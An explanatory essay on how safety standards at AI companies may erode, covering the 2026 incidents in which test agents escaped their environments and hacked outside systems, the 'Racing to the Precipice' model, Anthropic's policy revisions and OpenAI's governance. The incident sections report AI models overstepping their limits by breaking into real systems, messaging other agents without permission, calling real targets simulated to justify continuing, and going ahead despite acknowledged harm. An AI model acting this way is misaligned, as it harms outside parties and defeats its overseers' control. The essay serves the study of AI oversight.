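The drivers may have been rational. A rover with a 40% chance of failing in each storm would survive three in a row only about one time in five, so its good record could be a reason to doubt the 40% figure. That defense doesn't work for the first experiment, where the manager made the same decisions in every version and only luck differed. Neither experiment put anyone's life or career at stake, but they suggest that people can mistake a near miss for a success even without pressure from a boss or a deadline.

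### The case that AI companies are on the same path

Barkett and colleagues argue that four conditions preceded *Challenger* and other disasters, and that all four are present in AI companies. The first is production pressure, which makes safety work look like an obstacle. They think competition between AI companies and between the US and China has made this pressure unusually strong. The second is false assurance from past success. When a model passes its tests and its release goes smoothly, people take this as proof that both the model and the tests are good, which makes it harder to argue for stricter tests next time.

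The third condition is structural secrecy, in which work divides among teams and warnings get lost between them, even if no one hides anything. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant habitually worked around small faults informally, so people who could have acted on the faults did not learn of them before the partial meltdown in 1979. In AI companies, the safety researchers who find a problem often cannot change the decision to release. The last condition is the weakening of independent oversight, as when US regulators let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. AI developers mostly write, run and enforce their own safety tests.

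The first and last conditions are easy to observe from outside. It is harder to show that past success has made anyone less careful, because that depends on what people inside the companies were thinking. Barkett and colleagues cite researchers who left AI companies between 2024 and 2026, several of whom describe standards slipping as release after release caused no visible trouble. These accounts are valuable, but people who leave in protest are not representative of the staff.

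Barkett and colleagues admit that "consistency is not proof". Departures and rewritten safety policies could also mean that companies are learning and adapting under difficult conditions, and the full evidence of normalization becomes available only after a disaster. The researchers propose checking whether policy changes tend to follow new safety findings or rivals' moves. They also concede that AI companies are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, but they doubt that awareness is enough.

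### The 2026 testing incidents

In 2026, several AI models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of what their staff noticed beforehand, so these incidents allow a partial check of whether a run without accidents lowers safety standards.

In May, METR published its study of AI agents inside four companies. The study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping test environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

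OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in late May a team at the company noticed forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages with other agents without permission. On June 27 a security alert led staff to similar activity in a hacking test. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI closed the security holes it had found and resumed testing on July 7. The next day agents got out again, and by July 13 they had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

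The order of events resembles the O-ring story, but over about seven weeks. People saw an anomaly, judged it tolerable or fixed its immediate effects, and carried on until it came back worse. But we lack evidence that the earlier episodes reassured anyone. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or realize how much the communication mattered. That sounds more like structural secrecy than false assurance.

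To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to know why the on-call team let the test continue in June. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. OpenAI's blog post says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says only that they "could have".

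The outside review doesn't fill this gap because it left out May, when OpenAI's staff first saw the warning signs. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days at OpenAI and covers June 26 to July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports an even narrower assignment, beginning on July 7.

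After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own records of 141,006 test runs. It reported on July 30 that it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that their targets were part of a simulation.

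In September, after finding the January incident and studying the first three more closely, Anthropic changed its assessment and attributed the behavior to two forms of misalignment. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they pursued their task even when doing so could cause harm. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 kept calling its surroundings simulated despite clear evidence that they were real. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute later reviewed a separate attempt by the same model to attack a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model often acknowledged that it could harm a real person and went ahead anyway.

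Anthropic had already described milder forms of both problems in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Claude Fable 5, for example, had talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. This is the closest parallel to the O-rings, because Anthropic documented a flaw and kept releasing models, and the flaw then turned up in a more serious form. Anthropic says the incidents are more severe than what it had reported before but are not a new kind of failure. At NASA, Mulloy similarly asked whether new damage fell within past experience. But Anthropic treated the familiar flaw as more serious than it had thought, and admitted that its tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

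Some of Anthropic's earlier actions are also evidence against a simple decline in safety standards. In April, before it had found any of these incidents, the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty and brought those back only after repairs. But the same post reports that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

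Both companies tightened their safeguards afterwards. Anthropic paused its hacking tests, added a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and asked its testing partners to verify before each evaluation that the test environment is sealed. It also agreed to an investigation by METR. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to tests like the one that went wrong. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Whoever wants to continue now has the burden of proof, unlike at Thiokol, where engineers had to prove that they should stop.

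Standards could slip again in how people judge the results of Anthropic's new tests. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic calls the lower rate concerning, but if people came to regard 30% as normal, a later model that did so 20% of the time would look safe.

The theory is about what happens when nothing goes wrong, so the tightening does not refute it. NASA redesigned the booster joint after *Challenger*, but in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after years of accepting damage from falling foam. OpenAI's 30-minute rule will face a harder test after its staff have dealt with a year of false alarms.

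## How competition has changed companies' safety commitments

Competition can lead a company to lower its safety standards even if it has not become complacent. The company may believe a safeguard is worth having and still give it up, because its rivals have not adopted it or because it expects to fall behind while building it.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this incentive mathematically. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams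 took.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking, and the less ground a team gains by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can benefit by departing alone. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose

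*s* = µ / (*en*)

or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

When two teams compete with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team lowered its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 51%. Winning is worth 0.5 to it, since its AI works half the time, and losing is worth nothing, so it would gain 0.005. But it would also add 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. This cancels the gain, so neither team has a reason to cut safety further.

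A team's safety cuts can cause a disaster only if that team wins, which is less likely when it has more rivals. With five teams, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so the added risk from the same cut lowers a team's expected payoff by 0.002. The teams therefore keep cutting until their safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

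| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Having fewer teams usually does too, except in some cases where skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, but its safety level is only its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, the level of enmity. If it took more care, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it, so in a very close race the leader takes almost no precautions.

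That result is about knowing how capable rivals are. The teams in the model can't show each other their precautions or agree on a minimum, so the result isn't an argument against disclosing safety measures.

The model shows how teams that all want to avoid disaster can still end up with a high chance of one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might get there gradually, each trimming its precautions a little in response to the others. The percentages are not forecasts, however, because the race in the model happens once and has one winner, whereas frontier developers release a series of AI models and can correct some mistakes between them. Customers may also prefer a safer product, in which case precautions help a company compete. The model also leaves out governments, which could punish a careless team, and assumes that only the winner can do harm, although in 2026 AI models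 from several companies broke into outside systems.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He accepts that there is also a race to the bottom, and that a leading company raises others' standards but also speeds everyone up. The spread of safety frameworks supports the optimistic view, though the later history of the first one is less encouraging. Anthropic published that framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, counts 11 companies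 that have followed in all.

### Anthropic's early revisions

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to put the matching safeguards in place, and it committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not.

A year later, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the policy and listed four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced a placeholder test of autonomy without updating the policy, although the policy arguably required this. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. In one area, the tests could not establish the safety margin the policy required, a sixfold gap in scale between current models and dangerous ones. Anthropic judged that none of this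 had created more than minimal risk.

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, then relaxed several of the rules that Anthropic had failed to meet. It required comprehensive tests every six months instead of every three, or after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient methods). Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed teams to prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality. That is plausible, since a rushed test can miss a danger, but a longer interval also gives a model more time to change between tests. Anthropic also replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates, saying that the science of testing could not support a precise figure.

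Version 2.0 also replaced fixed tests with an argument that a model was still far enough from a threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. The new rule is stricter in principle because it places the burden of proof on those who say a model is safe. But outsiders can check whether a model passed a named test much more easily than whether an argument was good enough.

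The same version added a threshold for AI that could significantly speed up AI research, along with internal critique and outside expert input on the company's assessments. It demoted the threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, so that reaching it would prompt more tests and faster preparation instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which protects model weights from theft. Previously, the only insiders the standard didn't require protection against were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees would be capable of stealing one. This may well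 be right, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first put its ASL-3 safeguards into use and had to meet the standard.

Anthropic did not cite competitors as a reason for any of these changes, but its written promises had always been conditional, with an escape clause that covered competitors' behavior. Williams and Freund trace the clause to the 2023 version, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards catastrophe. The second version required much less. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. It would then also press the US government to act.

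### The end of the pause commitment

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, removed language implying that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

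When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give governments and other companies clear evidence that they needed to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness.

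Some of the later safeguards were also impossible for any one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites the research organization RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought that would defeat the purpose.

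The race model supports part of this reasoning. A team that raises its safety alone becomes more likely to lose, and the outcome then depends on the winner's safety level. But every team can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, they reach the dangerous equilibrium. The argument also depends on Anthropic's judgment that whoever overtook it would be less careful, and no company can judge that neutrally. Anthropic gave up the commitment before keeping it had forced the company to fall behind, and it acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

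Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the promise was binding. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. The critics therefore have a fair complaint, even though the policy had always allowed for revision.

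Williams and Freund were at first "rather negative" about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They had worried that without the pause commitment, Anthropic would be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company that admits to high risk in a published report and carries on probably avoids the scandal it would face for breaking a promise to pause. A real pause could also have alerted governments to the danger.

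They changed their minds partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If the company kept the promise to pause in its policy and then invoked the escape clause, it would have a reason to understate how much its models added to the danger. The old policy also gave it a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt. They concluded that it was better for the company to be open about what it would actually do. Version 3.0 also left all existing safeguards in place and weakened only promises about future ones.

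Despite their approval, they want Anthropic to push harder for regulation, since its own argument implies that only collective action will work, and to promise a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new disclosures.

### What Anthropic added

In Version 3.0, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. The reports cover released models and some internal ones. Anthropic must acknowledge significant risks even if its models contribute relatively little to them compared with other developers' models.

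The reports have been more informative than some critics expected. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits he was wrong to doubt them. In the August 2026 edition, Anthropic disclosed that it had an internal model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and planned to keep it for its own use. It also disclosed mistakes, such as training directly on misaligned behavior, and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

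Outside reviewers have publicly disagreed with parts of the reports. Anthropic concluded in February that the risk of catastrophe through automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported that conclusion. Anthropic has to commission such a review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request one.

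The other main addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not promise to achieve. In October the company met one of these goals almost three months early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters and compared the results with those of the outside hackers it pays to do the same. Anthropic made this useful improvement without a binding commitment, but nonbinding goals will be harder to keep when they conflict with a release date.

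Version 3.4 also contains promises that depend on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay until it does.
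- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

These promises don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't commit to doing so. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least caution in a close race. Anthropic, like the leading team in that model, promises the most care when it has the biggest lead.

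### The moving threshold for automated research

The threshold for AI that automates AI research is the part of its safety policy that Anthropic has rewritten most often. In March 2025 the company split this threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. If a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how the company had mitigated them.

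On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 capability threshold. It published a sabotage risk report anyway, because ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it liked. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced that threshold in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with a single new one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The earlier requirement to make an affirmative case became a recommendation that the industry make a "strong argument".

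The April revision specified that progress meant the overall capabilities of AI, not the productivity of researchers. By autumn, employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge their own productivity. But if a doubling of productivity had been enough, Anthropic would have struggled to deny that it had crossed the threshold.

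In July Anthropic added that the threshold applies only if AI makes progress faster than before. It does not apply if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, because progress might then stay steady rather than accelerate. The current test requires progress at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. For example, if a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause of the faster progress. Alternatively, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

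These changes made the definition clearer and, for the most part, harder to meet. Then, in November, Anthropic declared that it had met it.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled drew on the company's scores on a combined capability index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to establish whether the rate has doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

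Five days later, on November 10, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share offering. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

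Anthropic's declaration that a model had crossed the threshold is evidence against the view that the company rewrites the threshold whenever it gets close, since it could have waited for a model that undeniably qualified. But crossing the threshold now has milder consequences for the company than it once would have, which makes an honest declaration easier. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead also covers models it will soon develop, whereas outside review is required only for reports on models that have already crossed the threshold.

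Mowshowitz expects developers to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed the threshold. He accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he thinks they should need much stronger reasons to relax a rule when a model is about to trigger it.

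### The pattern in the revisions

The table shows the main changes and Anthropic's reasons for them.

| Date | Change | Stated reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Six months between full tests instead of three | Frequent tests crowded out better ones | Looser |
| Oct 2024 | Argued cases replace fixed tests | Fixed tests miss new dangers or are too cautious | Mixed: stricter burden of proof, harder to check |
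| Oct 2024 | New threshold for AI research | Progress could outpace safety work | Tighter |
| Mar 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels | Looser |
| May 2025 | Security standard excludes more insiders | Theft by employees adds little to this risk | Looser |
| Feb 2026 | Implied pause commitment dropped | A lone pause could put careless developers in front | Looser |
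| Feb 2026 | Risk Reports and Roadmap | More openness, and pressure to improve | Tighter |
| Feb 2026 | Promises that depend on competitors | Avoiding a race to the bottom | Tighter, in limited cases |
| Apr 2026 | Research threshold excludes mere productivity gains | Clarifying the original intent | Looser |
| Apr 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None given | Tighter |
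| May 2026 | Narrower threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Closer fit to the main danger | Looser |
| Jul 2026 | Research threshold requires actual acceleration | Steady progress may stay steady | Looser |
| Jul 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a public report | Formalizing what it already did | Tighter |

Most of the changes that tightened Anthropic's policy require the company to publish or explain something, while most of those that loosened it affect rules that could have delayed a model or required an expensive safeguard. A company under competitive pressure would probably revise its policy this way, but so would one that had found its early rules unworkable. Whether the changes amount to drift depends on how good the reasons for them were.

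Barkett and colleagues suggested checking whether changes to safety commitments follow safety findings or rivals' moves. For Anthropic, the answer is mixed. It made the 2024 changes after missing some of its own requirements, and the 2025 security change coincided with the first use of the standard. The company first gave competition as the main reason in February 2026, and it cited what rivals might do rather than anything specific they had done. Competition may also have influenced the earlier decisions, but the changelog isn't enough to establish that.

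### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Sam Coggins and colleagues analyzed this version and concluded that it did not guarantee any particular safety practice and left the chief executive free to deploy very dangerous models.

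In its framework, as revised in 2025, Google DeepMind recommends some safeguards to the whole industry and makes its own adoption of them depend partly on whether other developers adopt them too. Anthropic moved closer to this position in 2026, when it separated its plans from its recommendations. Semafor reports that the chief executives of both companies have suggested that no single developer can slow down without help from regulators.

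Under clauses like these, a developer that relaxes its safeguards because of a careless competitor gives the next developer a reason to do the same, and the weakest safeguards in the industry can gradually become the standard. Requiring developers to announce such changes publicly helps, because it gives outsiders a chance to object before other developers follow.

However, companies do sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The pause came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so it shows that a company may pause after a serious incident, but leaves open whether one would do so after only a warning. OpenAI then cited the disadvantage of pausing as a reason for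 common standards.

### Proposals for shared limits

By late 2026, the heads of the leading companies were openly asking for a way to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that Amodei called for a slower pace in the autumn and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

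OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a more specific mechanism on November 22. Developers would agree on limits to how capable their models could become, and would not cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made this a company proposal on November 30, with limits that could rise as safeguards improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked other leading developers to make the same commitment.

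Pachocki, Altman and Brockman would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model typically gives the correct next piece a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Better predictors have lower perplexity. The measure is attractive because developers can calculate it precisely, whereas Anthropic has had to rewrite its threshold for automated research repeatedly. But for a fair comparison, companies would have to use the same text and divide it into pieces in the same way, or correct for the difference.

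Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Developers often train models further by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at research or hacking without making it better at predicting text. If perplexity were the only measure, a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. The limit's effectiveness would depend heavily on the other evaluations that OpenAI wants to use alongside it.

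A good shared limit would change the incentive that Armstrong and colleagues describe, because skimping on safety would no longer win the race if no team could use the extra speed to go past the limit. It could also give Anthropic some of the evidence about its competitors that it says it needs before it will commit to matching them. But each company would need to trust the others to measure honestly, including on models they never release.

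Six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Altman presented the discussion of perplexity as a way to further the accord's goals, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Pachocki did not propose a figure for the first limit or say when it should take effect, but he warned that AI could begin accelerating its own development as early as 2027.

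## How boards, safety teams and dissenters lose influence

Any limit on AI development, whether a company sets it alone or agrees on it with rivals, depends on people inside the company who can insist on it. These people can lose influence even if their jobs and formal powers stay the same. The managers whose decisions they check may control their budgets and careers. Their warnings may become milder as they are passed up to senior leaders, and the people who object most strongly may leave.

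### Structural secrecy and the loss of *Columbia*

Structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for the loss of information through ordinary division of labor, also happens between levels of an organization. Senior people only have time to read summaries. Each summary leaves out some of a warning's detail, and the people at the top often lack the expertise to notice what is missing.

After *Challenger*, the presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority across the agency, and NASA created one. On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch. The shuttle broke apart on its return two weeks later, killing all seven astronauts.

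The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA's safety office had never had the power the Challenger commission intended. Its head had no direct authority over safety staff at NASA's centers, whose funding came from the programs they were checking. These staff also couldn't carry out detailed analyses of their own, so in meetings they could either accept the shuttle program's engineering or argue against people who had more data.

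While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers tried to get military images of the wing. One request went through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, and managers canceled it after they couldn't find anyone with a formal requirement for the images. The managers wouldn't request images without evidence that the damage was dangerous, which the engineers couldn't provide without the images. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it.

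The engineers' findings also became more reassuring as they moved up to managers. One slide's title suggested that the test data erred on the side of caution. Further down, the slide put the foam's volume at 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. Safety representatives attended the managers' meetings but stayed passive. The investigators recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own money and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

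Barkett and colleagues see the same weakness in AI companies. They are younger than NASA was, and their researchers may find it easier to reach the chief executive. But some leaders at OpenAI, too, did not know of an early warning sign before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the for-profit business that built its models. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed chief executive Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Altman returned within five days, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats.

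People still disagree about how much safety had to do with the dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed it for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust and not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. Both accounts could be true, because a board that can't rely on what its chief executive tells it can't oversee safety, even if it has no objection to a particular product.

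OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last, because staff threatened to leave and the company was worth little without them. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale. In the scenario *AI 2027*, staff protests also save the chief executive's job. Employees' influence over their employer can therefore weaken a safety check as well as strengthen one.

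Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School compare OpenAI's directors to those of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to end sales by the Israeli licensee, and Unilever responded by giving the licensee permanent rights. Fried argues that OpenAI's directors also achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed while they and several safety researchers left. The comparison shows the danger of a drastic power that directors can use only once. But OpenAI's directors may have had few milder options if they were right that they were being misled.

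### The departures of 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised share. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research.

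That reason is plausible, because safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can influence it earlier. But they may also end up reporting to managers with a release date to meet, as NASA's safety engineers did. In August Kokotajlo, who had left that spring, estimated that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term safety of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. In October the company closed another team, led by Miles Brundage, which had advised it on its readiness for such AI. Brundage, who was leaving, said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready.

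OpenAI strengthened one check the same year. In May it created the Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member. In September it removed Altman from the committee and made the committee an independent overseer under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

### What the nonprofit kept in 2025

OpenAI wanted a more conventional corporate structure because it needed to raise very large sums. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. After negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI instead turned the business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and remove every director.

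The agreement is stricter on safety and security issues, where directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, according to the California Department of Justice (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Kolter attends the company's board meetings and is given all the safety information its directors receive. The Safety and Security Committee therefore does not have to rely only on management's summaries.

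The coalition Not For Private Gain had opposed the restructuring and still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) it called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan. Fried is more doubtful. He told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board and that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. If so, most of the people who can dismiss the company's directors are company directors themselves.

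Delaware required the Foundation to have, within a year of the restructuring, at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board, including the safety committee's chair, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the safety committee in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, as Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

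Christiano helped develop a standard method of training AI models from human feedback, so he can judge technical evidence for himself. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. OpenAI's willingness to appoint such a critic is evidence against a steady decline in its oversight.

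The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, but outsiders can't easily tell how it uses that power. OpenAI released its Astra model in early September, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. About a week later, TechCrunch noted that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. The committee may have questioned management hard in private or accepted its account.

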